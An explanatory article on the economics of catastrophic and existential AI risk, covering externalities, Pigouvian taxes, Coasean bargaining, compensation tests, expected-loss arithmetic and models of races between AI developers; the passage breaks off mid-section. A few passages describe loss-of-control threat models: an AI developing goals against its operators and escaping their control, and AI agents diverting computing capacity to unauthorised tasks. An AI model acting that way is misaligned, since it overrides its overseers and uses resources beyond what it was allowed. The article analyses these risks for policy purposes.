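# Externalities, surplus and the economics of catastrophic and existential AI risk

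## What economists mean by externality and surplus

The economics of catastrophic and existential AI risk applies welfare economics to the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems or the end of humanity. Welfare economics is the study of whether a change leaves people better or worse off. Surplus is the gap between what something is worth to people and what it costs. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and who neither pay nor are paid for it. Economists developed these ideas by studying bridges, factory smoke and straying cattle. The ideas rest on assumptions that hold well enough in such cases but may not hold for a risk of extinction.

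### Surplus in a small market

Suppose seven households in a town each want one sack of charcoal, and seven charcoal burners can each make one. The keenest household would pay up to $12 for a sack, the next $11, and so on down to $6. The most a household would pay is called its willingness to pay. The lowest-cost burner can make a sack for $1, the next for $2, and so on up to $7. At a price of $6.50, six households buy and six burners sell. Economists draw the households' figures as a demand curve. In guidance for its analysts, the US Environmental Protection Agency explains the height of that curve as the most a buyer would pay for one more unit (EPA 2024).

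The household that would have paid $12 and pays $6.50 gains $5.50. This gain is its consumer surplus, the most a buyer would pay minus what the buyer does pay. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, traces the measure to the economist Alfred Marshall. Consumer surplus totals $18 across the six households. Producer surplus is the price minus the cost of making the sack, and it also totals $18 across the six burners. The market therefore creates a total surplus of $36. A price of $6.90 would move $2.40 from buyers to burners and leave the total unchanged.

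Now let the smoke from each sack do $4 of damage to the laundry and gardens of neighbours who neither buy nor make charcoal.

| Sack | Worth to buyer | Cost to burner | Surplus | Surplus less smoke damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $1 | $11 | $7 |
| 2 | $11 | $2 | $9 | $5 |
| 3 | $10 | $3 | $7 | $3 |
| 4 | $9 | $4 | $5 | $1 |
| 5 | $8 | $5 | $3 | –$1 |
| 6 | $7 | $6 | $1 | –$3 |

Buyers and burners still trade six sacks, because the smoke costs them nothing. The town as a whole gains $12 from six sacks but would gain $16 from four, so the market produces two sacks too many, which wastes $4. A ban would waste more, since the first four sacks are worth making even with the smoke.

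The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard account of this divergence in *The Economics of Welfare*. It arises when one person, while providing a paid service to another, incidentally helps or harms third parties who can't practicably be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. His examples of harm include rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land from a game preserve and motor cars that wear out the roads. His examples of benefit include lighthouses, lamps over front doors that also light the street, and, "most important of all", scientific research. Pigou also included war among the harms. Where a foreign investment leads to a war, or to preparations against one, he wanted the cost deducted from the investors' interest when calculating the nation's gain, and he thought the result might well be negative.

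### Losses that work only through prices

Setting the smoke aside, suppose an eighth burner arrives who can make a sack for $1. The price falls to $6, and the burner whose costs were $6 drops out. The six established sellers each lose 50 cents, or $3 in total, and the six households each save 50 cents, also $3. The newcomer earns $5, so total surplus rises by $5, from $36 to $41.

Economists call the established burners' loss a pecuniary externality because it comes through the price, and someone else gains the money they lose. The smoke is a technological externality, a real loss that is no one else's gain. Pigou called it a "somewhat specious fallacy" to count the lost value of old plant as a cost of a new method, since by that reasoning the railways should have compensated the canals. He answered the objection that old machines may stop producing altogether by noting that new machinery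 takes over a sale only when it can undercut the lowest price at which the old machinery would have earned anything.

This distinction helps classify the losses AI can cause. A translation agency that loses clients to an AI system suffers a pecuniary loss, while its former clients save money. When an attacker uses an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients' losses are not matched by savings for any buyer.

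### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that cause uncharged harms and pay bounties to those that bring unpaid benefits. He cited the special taxes on alcohol, and the British petrol duty that paid for roads. A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of one more unit, here $4 a sack. Buyers then pay $8.50, burners keep $4.50, and four sacks are sold. Consumer and producer surplus are $8 each, and the government collects $16, which equals the remaining smoke damage. The town's net gain from the trade is therefore $16, the most it can be. The tax has internalised the harm, because the people who cause it now pay for it. Output falls to the right level whether or not the government passes the $16 on to the neighbours.

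Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this way of thinking blames one side for a reciprocal problem, since sparing the neighbours harms the burners. His example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy three tons of crop a year and three steers destroy six, at $1 a ton, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 for keeping it. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he forgoes by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs. The liability rule therefore affects how wealthy each of them is, but not the size of the herd.

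Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm more cheaply than the injurer. Coase imagined a farmer who spends $10 to grow a $12 crop, $3 of which a rancher's cattle would eat. The farmer would leave the field fallow for anything over $2, and a rancher liable for the damage would pay anything under $3. If the rancher could only compensate the farmer for damaged crops, the farmer would keep planting, even though the $3 of damage exceeds the field's $2 profit.

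Coase's argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which he called "a very unrealistic assumption". To trade a right, both sides must know who holds it, find each other, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage that, but Coase thought government regulation might well do better than the market when smoke affects a large number of people. He also warned that regulators are fallible and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest course.

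*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, gives a series of examples in which these conditions become harder to meet. Neighbours can accept free bread as compensation for a bakery's noise. Air pollution across a city requires a government to act, and global pollution requires many governments to agree. The last example is the risk that AI kills everyone, which is global, delayed and disputed. A reader commented that transaction costs would be high because it is hard to tell which AI systems are dangerous, but thought weak property rights were a bigger obstacle, since an AI takeover could crush the governments that enforce them. The essayist agreed that these rights are not strong enough.

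### Public goods

Some external benefits reach everyone at once. HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's manual for judging public spending, defines a public good as one whose use nobody can restrict and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Its examples are national security and flood defences. Suppose a flood wall costs $20,000 and is worth $50 to each of a thousand households. The wall is worth $50,000 to the town, but no household would build it alone, and each does best if the others pay. Markets therefore supply too little of such goods. A lower risk of human extinction is a public good on the largest scale, because it protects everyone alive.

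### The compensation test

Nearly every policy hurts someone, so economists need a rule for weighing gains against losses. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each published one, under which a change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example, as Feldman recounts it, was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws. The repeal made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question, outside the economist's competence.

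In the charcoal town, a cut from six sacks to four costs buyers and burners $4 of surplus and spares the neighbours $8 of damage. The neighbours could compensate them for the $4 and still be $4 better off, so the cut passes the test. Cost-benefit analysis applies the same test to roads and regulations by adding up gains and losses in money. Surplus is the natural unit for this because, as Hicks (1939) pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, consumer surplus measures the compensation buyers would need if the product disappeared.

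Hicks saw no general principle that compensation should always follow, but he worried that reforms made without it had left "a roll of victims". In *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, David Friedman argues that as long as nobody makes the payments, some people gain and others lose, so calling the result an improvement means comparing one person's welfare with another's, which the compensation test was meant to avoid.

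The test also requires the change to be marginal, meaning small enough to leave prices, incomes and the value of money roughly unchanged. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a policy alters the mix of goods in an economy, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. Feldman calls unchanging relative prices the standard assumption of cost-benefit studies, and HM Treasury tells officials to ignore effects on national output, partly because most proposals are too small to have a noticeable effect. When outcomes are uncertain, the analyst needs their probabilities to weight them and add them up. The test also requires the losers to be alive to receive the money, at least in principle.

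### Harms from advanced AI

The AI harms in question arise through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person or a state uses an AI system to help make a dangerous pathogen, or to break into the computers that run power grids and hospitals. In loss of control, no one has to intend harm. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a research guide, describes it as a principal-agent problem, in which the human operator is the principal and the AI is the agent. The AI may have developed goals that conflict with the operator's, and if it becomes far more intelligent than the operator, the operator can no longer control it. People might also lose control gradually, as AI replaces them in the economy and in government, and institutions come to depend on them less. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems.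 An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Such a loss could include a world in which people survive but have no power over their future.

The definition of an externality sets no limit on the size of the harm, so it also applies to catastrophic and existential risks, as does the practice of weighing costs against benefits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses physics experiments at the RHIC particle collider, accepts that no risk is worth taking without a benefit. It allows that a cost-benefit analysis might show that a ceiling on the risk far below one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year is too strict, but the benefit cannot make the risk itself negligible.

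The marginal assumption holds for small reductions in risk but not for the catastrophe itself. A safety measure that cuts everyone's chance of dying this year by one in a million does not change wages or the price of bread, and an analyst can treat it much like a crash barrier. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would change wages, land prices and the worth of a dollar to the survivors, and Scitovsky's reversals can arise under those conditions. The harm would also grow unevenly, unlike the smoke at a constant $4 a sack. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) describes how Covid-19 patients filled the hospitals of Lombardy and New York, so that further cases also displaced other people in critical condition. Even the ordinary discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight, includes an allowance for catastrophe. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary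 guidance discounting* assumes a probability of catastrophic risk of 1.0%. A fixed figure is adequate for appraising a bridge, but not for a policy whose purpose is to change that figure.

Probabilities are harder to estimate. Computer break-ins are common enough to leave a record, but there are no past cases of humanity losing control of machines more intelligent than itself. In a fat-tailed distribution, outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme, so a single event can outweigh all earlier ones combined and make past averages unreliable. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* concludes that traditional cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are this unreliable. HM Treasury also warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare and extreme costs, such as those of a pandemic.

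The compensation test is the hardest to apply to extinction, because afterwards there would be no losers to pay and no winners to pay them. An economist can instead apply it beforehand by asking each person's willingness to accept, the smallest payment they would take to bear the risk. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) reports experiments in 1998 and 2009 in which researchers asked people whether they would swallow one pill, in return for money, from a stack containing a deadly one. The standard theory of choice implies that everyone would accept if the stack were large enough, because the chance of death would approach zero while the payment stayed the same. Some subjects refused however large the stack was. No payment could compensate them, so a strict reading of the test would let them block any project that adds to their risk of death, including road-building. People not yet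 born have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot say what payment they would accept.

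## Catastrophic AI risk as an external cost

The argument that catastrophic AI risk is an externality has three premises: a company that trains or releases a more powerful AI system raises the chance of a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the company does not have to pay for putting them at risk. If all three are true, the company will take more risk than is best for society as a whole, for the same reason that the charcoal burners make two sacks too many.

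AI companies largely concede that their work adds to the risk. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, and the risk added by any one release is smaller and unknown.

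Most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are third parties. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents held developers and governments mainly responsible for most AI risks but judged other people the most vulnerable. Airline passengers also depend on manufacturers and regulators for their safety, but they choose to fly and pay a fare, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used an AI system.

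Insurance premiums, court damages and share prices might each put a price on catastrophic AI risk, but each falls short. Premiums could rise with the danger, but Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts could award damages, but a firm can pay only what it owns. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this "judgment-proof" problem among three reasons why AI firms underinvest in safety. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines share prices by modelling an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the probability of a loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Investors pay less for assets exposed to that loss, but each takes its probability as given. Prices can therefore fall as the danger grows without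 giving any investor a reason to reduce it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones writes of "clearly huge externalities" to what the AI labs do. He calls the outcome without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Jones offers this as a closing remark and does not derive it. His model has a single representative person who decides how much to spend on safety, so it contains no outsiders to bear an external cost.

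### The gap in dollars

Suppose a release carries a 0.1% risk of killing everyone in the United States. With 340 million Americans, that is 340,000 expected deaths. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, a figure based on what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. The expected loss is therefore $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person. If the firm is worth $1 trillion and the catastrophe would wipe it out, its owners bear an expected loss of $1 billion, which is 1/3,400 of the expected loss to Americans.

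Anthropic ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that value, its owners' expected loss would be $1.75 billion.

The ratio of 3,400 to one depends on the size of the disaster but not on its probability. If the risk were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the owners would lose $1 million in expectation and Americans would lose $3.4 billion. A catastrophe that killed 1% of Americans could also bankrupt the firm, but the ratio would then be only 34 to one. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its share of the loss shrinks as the disaster grows.

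This gap affects which releases go ahead. If a release would earn the firm $10 billion, its owners gain on average at any risk below 1%. If the firm also had to count the loss of American lives, and nobody else gained from the release, it would be worthwhile only at a risk below one in 340,000.

The gap also affects how much firms spend on safety. Suppose six months of extra testing would cost the firm $5 billion and halve the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The lower risk would be worth $1.7 trillion to Americans but only $500 million to the firm's owners, so a firm that looked only at its profits would skip the tests. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, expresses the problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal benefit to society of effort to reduce the risk (M) exceeds the marginal benefit to whoever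 makes that effort.

Real firms consider more than profits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run. It also predicts that firms will invest less in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help could be all three. Anthropic acknowledged that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

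### Developers would die too

Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, an AI developer could not escape human extinction. Some critics of the externality argument therefore say that developers already have every reason to be careful. On this view, developers who take too much risk do so out of ignorance, and the remedy is research into the dangers, not a tax. Developers do bear part of the loss, and the table shows how large a part, valuing every life at $10 million.

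| Who decides | What they count | Expected loss at a 0.1% risk | Compared with the loss to everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One executive | Her own life | $10,000 | One part in 8 billion |
| A firm | Its value of $1 trillion | $1 billion | About 0.001% |
| The United States | 340 million lives | $3.4 trillion | About 4% |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion lives | $80 trillion | 100% |

Rich people pay more than average for their own safety, so suppose the executive values her life at $1 billion. At a 0.1% risk of death, her expected loss is $1 million. If she owns 1% of the firm, a release that earns it $10 billion brings her $100 million. A selfish executive who knew the risk exactly would go ahead. She would hold back only if her concern for her family and everyone else led her to value avoiding the catastrophe at more than $100 billion.

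Counting the lives of its 5,000 employees adds only $50 million to the firm's expected loss of $1 billion. Counting its shareholders' lives could add far more, since millions of people may own the firm through their pension funds. But managers answer to those savers only for the value of their shares.

A country bears much more of the loss. A US government that cared only about Americans would still have $3.4 trillion at stake, which could justify a lot of precaution. It would ignore losses to the other 96% of the world's people. Their share of the total loss would be less than 96% if measured by willingness to pay, because most are poorer than Americans.

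The present generation's share of the loss depends on a disputed question in ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never come to exist lose nothing, so the present generation bears the whole loss. On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, extinction also destroys the value of all future lives. Jones considers a modest version that counts one future generation, as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American. This triples the total loss, so people now alive bear a third of it. If everyone who might ever live counts, perhaps trillions of people, the present generation's share is close to zero.

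Tan (2025) formalizes the reply to the critics in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Each would lose D in a catastrophe. Each counts its own loss in full but ignores the other's, although together they would lose 2D, so both deploy earlier than would be best for the pair. With more people at risk, each decision-maker counts a smaller fraction of the total loss.

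Developers also doubt that holding back would make them safer, because a rival might build the same system. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has indicated that he takes part in AI development because he believes it would happen without him. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies similar reasoning to an employee, who would simply be replaced after resigning. A reader objected that this does not excuse a chief executive, who controls the firm's resources. That control makes the executive's choice matter more, but it does not increase her share of the loss.

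Ignorance also plays a part. A post quoted by TheWrap claims that many people at OpenAI have "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but feel locked in a race. External costs make ignorance worse because they weaken the incentive to learn. If the firm's owners face an expected loss of $1 billion, finding out how to avoid it is worth at most that much to them, but could be worth up to $3.4 trillion to Americans.

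### A cost imposed before any disaster

The external cost of an AI release is the risk it imposes today, whether or not the catastrophe ever happens. Police fine a driver for speeding past a school even when no child is hurt, because the driver has exposed the children to a danger their parents would have paid to avoid. At a 0.1% risk, the external cost of an AI release is $10,000 for each American. A reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* likewise called AI work an externality "at least in expectation".

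*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a second cost that does not depend on the outcome: people's fear and society's response to it. But fear is a poor measure of the external cost. The paper points out that developers often gain by claiming that their models are more powerful than others, which can increase fear without changing the danger. People may also be at risk without knowing it, in which case a measure based on fear would count no cost.

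Treating the risk itself as the harm matters most when a disaster would leave nobody alive to bring a claim. In the example, the catastrophe does not happen in 999 cases out of 1,000, so nobody has damage to claim for. In the remaining case, if the catastrophe is global, no claimants or courts remain. A legal system that charged only for completed harm would never collect anything for this risk, so any charge has to come before the catastrophe.

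Tan sees more scope for liability. A developer can't know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or cause a smaller disaster whose survivors could sue. The threat of those lawsuits can deter an unsafe release, which also lowers the risk of extinction. The strength of the deterrent depends on how likely the developer thinks a smaller disaster is, and on whether it expects to have enough money left to pay damages.

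### Why bargaining fails

Coase's ranchers and farmers could settle their dispute because there were few of them and they knew who held the right. If the law allowed an AI firm to impose the risk, the firm would cancel a release worth $10 billion to it for anything over that amount, or about $30 per American. The reduced risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, but, as with the flood wall, each would do best to let others pay. If the public did pay, new firms would have a reason to threaten the same release.

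If everyone instead has the right not to be exposed, the firm would need eight billion people to consent. At a dollar each, the paperwork alone would cost $8 billion of its $10 billion profit, and a single refusal would block the release. Parents might sign for their children, but nobody has clear authority to sign for people who will be born a century from now. The Australian Treasury lecture notes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, and describes the result as a missing market for survival.

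People disagree about which of these rights they hold, and the choice matters more here than it did for the rancher, who kept the same herd under either rule. People's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they can demand for accepting it. At a risk of 1%, the $10 million figure implies that each American would pay $100,000 to avoid it, which is more than a year's output per person and more than many could raise. If people instead had the right to refuse the risk, the firm would have to offer each of them at least that much, and perhaps far more.

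The victims of a global catastrophe also could not avoid the harm cheaply, as Coase's farmer could by leaving his field fallow, because nobody can move out of its range.

### Compensation when the losers would be dead

If the compensation test is applied before the release, the release passes only if those who gain from it could pay each person enough to accept the risk. For a 0.1% risk to everyone alive, the total payment would be about $80 trillion, far more than the firm is worth.

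A miner who takes extra pay for dangerous work knows that his family will keep the money if he dies. Extinction would leave no heirs, so money paid in advance for accepting that risk is useful only before the catastrophe, or if it never comes. The $10 million figure comes from risks that people take individually and that their families and communities would survive. People might therefore ask for more to accept a risk that would kill everyone they know.

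The test is easier to apply to a ban on the release, because the people whom the ban protects are alive and could pay the firm the $10 billion it gives up. But if the AI system would have helped researchers cure a cancer, some patients would die because of the ban, and no later payment could compensate them.

### External benefits

The example of those patients shows that the argument so far has left out external benefits. Pigou's most important example of an external benefit was scientific research, and AI may speed up research a great deal. Suppose the release is worth $5 trillion to people other than the firm, partly as consumer surplus and partly as knowledge that others use for free. If Americans receive all these benefits and their expected loss is $3.4 trillion, the release gives them a net gain of $1.6 trillion. A tax based only on the risk could stop the release.

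In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers suggests that AI's potential benefits and costs should both be measured in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, and that the trillions now invested in AI are small by comparison. He does not calculate whether the benefits or the costs are larger. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for society's benefit would accept an immediate, one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. In a talk, Jones reported that even quite risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. Because these estimates differ so much, the size of the possible catastrophe cannot by itself show that AI does more harm than good.

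More safety spending can be justified even if AI is beneficial overall. Suppose the six months of testing also costs users $200 billion by delaying AI's benefits. The tests are still worth doing, because halving the risk saves Americans $1.7 trillion. But the firm skips them, because they would cost it $5 billion and save it only $500 million. If the delay instead cost users more than $1.7 trillion, skipping the tests would be the right choice for Americans too.

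## Competition between developers and safety as a public good

Even a firm with no competitors would take too much risk with AI, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Competition adds a reason to hurry, since a slower firm may lose its market to a faster one. Economists use the term "business stealing" for profit that a firm gains at its rivals' expense. Business stealing and the risk to outsiders are separate externalities, and a remedy for one may leave the other in place.

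### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are each developing a powerful AI system and must choose whether to be careful or fast. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B | Expected loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A fast, B careful | 80 | 0 | 500 |
| Both fast | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

If developer B is careful, developer A earns 80 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 30 by being fast and nothing by being careful. A therefore earns more by being fast whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both are fast and earn 30, although each would earn 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

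When A alone switches from careful to fast, it gains 30 and B loses 50. Of B's loss, 30 is a transfer to A and 20 is waste. The expected loss to outsiders rises by 400, which neither firm counts.

If the firms sign a binding pact to be careful, they earn 100 between them instead of 60, so the pact ends the business stealing. It also cuts outsiders' expected loss from 1,000 to 100, but only because care is more profitable for the pair. If customers were eager enough for two fast firms to earn 60 each, the firms would agree to be fast, and outsiders would bear the full 1,000. If further testing cost each firm 10 and cut the remaining 100 under the careful pact to 20, it would save outsiders 80 at a total cost of 20, but the firms would have no reason to agree to it.

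A pact can also hurt customers if the firms use it to raise prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI labs work together on safety research, which gives them less opportunity to raise prices than an agreement about what to sell and when.

### When the firms could lose too

A firm has less to gain from breaking the pact if a catastrophe it caused would also destroy it. Suppose this danger lowers the value of being the only fast firm from 80 to 40. Each firm now does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

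In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. If firms learn only after a long delay that their rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. Faster detection usually helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, this can keep the firms from stopping even though both would have stopped at once with slower detection.

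In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart while knowledge of safety advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to restrain them could still be far too high for everyone else.

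Restraint is easier still if a second hastily built system adds to the danger. In the two-firm example, suppose a firm still earns 40 if it alone is fast, but if both are fast, each expects to lose 10 instead of earning 30. A firm then does best to be careful even if its rival is fast, because it earns nothing instead of losing 10. The only stable outcome is for both to be careful.

### Races with more than two developers

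*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. When µ is high, reducing safety gives a team little advantage. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, if they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

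Suppose no team knows how skilled it is. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and if that exceeds 1 the teams choose full safety. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. More information can increase the risk. If each of two fully hostile teams knows its own skill, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety.

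That model doesn't include an outcome in which nobody builds the AI, so it cannot show whether the teams would be better off without a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that they might be. Each firm in its model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they still race. In an article by the public policy school where she teaches, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

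A small example with invented numbers and formulas shows how this can happen. Each of n firms puts a share a of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and the probability that its system causes doom is also a. The first firm to reach AGI earns $100 billion if it avoids doom. Doom costs every firm its existing business, also worth $100 billion. In billions, the arrival of AGI is therefore worth this much to the average firm:

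100(1 − a)/n − 100a

If a is 25%, this comes to 12.5 for two firms, zero for three and −12.5 for six. If one of the six dropped out, it would have no chance of the prize and would still lose 25 on average when a rival reached AGI.

To see how firms choose a, let U be the value of staying in the race. A firm that moves a little more into speed is more likely to win now. Winning is worth 100(1 − a) − 100a, or 100 − 200a, but it ends the race, so the firm gives up U. The extra speed also makes doom more likely in cases where the firm would have won anyway. That costs 200a, because doom takes both the prize and the existing business. The firm stops when 100 − 200a − U = 200a, which gives:

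a = (100 − U)/400

If the race is worth nothing to the firms in it, the risk is therefore 25%. The risk is lower if the race is worth having, because firms then have something to lose by rushing, and higher if the race is a burden. Extra resources bring the end of the race nearer, which makes a good race better and a bad one worse. The table assumes that firms discount future profits at 10% a year. A firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI in ten years on average, or in one year with ten times the resources.

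| Number of firms | Value of staying in the race | Risk of doom | Value with ten times the resources | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 billion | 24% | $15 billion | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | –$9 billion | 27% | –$16 billion | 29% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number of firms, although extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. A limit on computing power would therefore make a crowded race less dangerous but could make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, merging six firms into two, each with three times the resources, cuts the risk from 27% to 23%. Mergers also have drawbacks, including higher prices. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington security think tank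 CNAS, warns that an AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it.

A commitment device makes a promise to go slowly hard to break, for instance by giving an outside auditor a veto over a firm's releases. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond by slowing down too. A public project that puts safety first can also make private firms more cautious. In the example, six firms would welcome such a project, because a safe public system might arrive first and spare them an expected loss. Two firms would expect to profit from the race, so they would see the project as a threat and take more risk, though the public project might still win.

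The model may also explain why AI executives ask for rules that they don't adopt on their own. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics of the September proposals warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

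### How much each externality matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the labs' haste comes from business stealing. In its model, three labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The numbers are illustrative and come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

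| | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race for a commercial prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximises the labs' joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over time) by at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from the lab's impatience for profit, 0.5 from its disregard for the other two labs' losses, and 7.5 from the chance of taking the prize from them.

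Business stealing looks dominant here partly because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. Its share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs already count each other's losses closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

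These figures leave out everyone outside the labs. The common rule stops at 69 months because another month would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, which is not worth the delay to the labs. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, that reduction would be worth about $8 trillion to them at $10 million a life. Stopping at 69 months would be best for Americans only if another month's delay in AI's benefits cost them at least that much.

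In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on development speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan calculates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would lose part of the safety benefit by racing faster. The same safety effort under a common speed limit would reduce the risk to 4%.

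In this model, restraint by a single lab achieves less than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of commitment might suggest. If one lab adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would still devote 35% of their computing power to capability research, down from 50%, and the risk would still be 57%. With a smaller prize, rivals might even speed up in response to a little restraint.

### Total effort and the weakest link

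A developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Safety is therefore a public good, but how far competition undermines it depends on how the developers' safety efforts combine.

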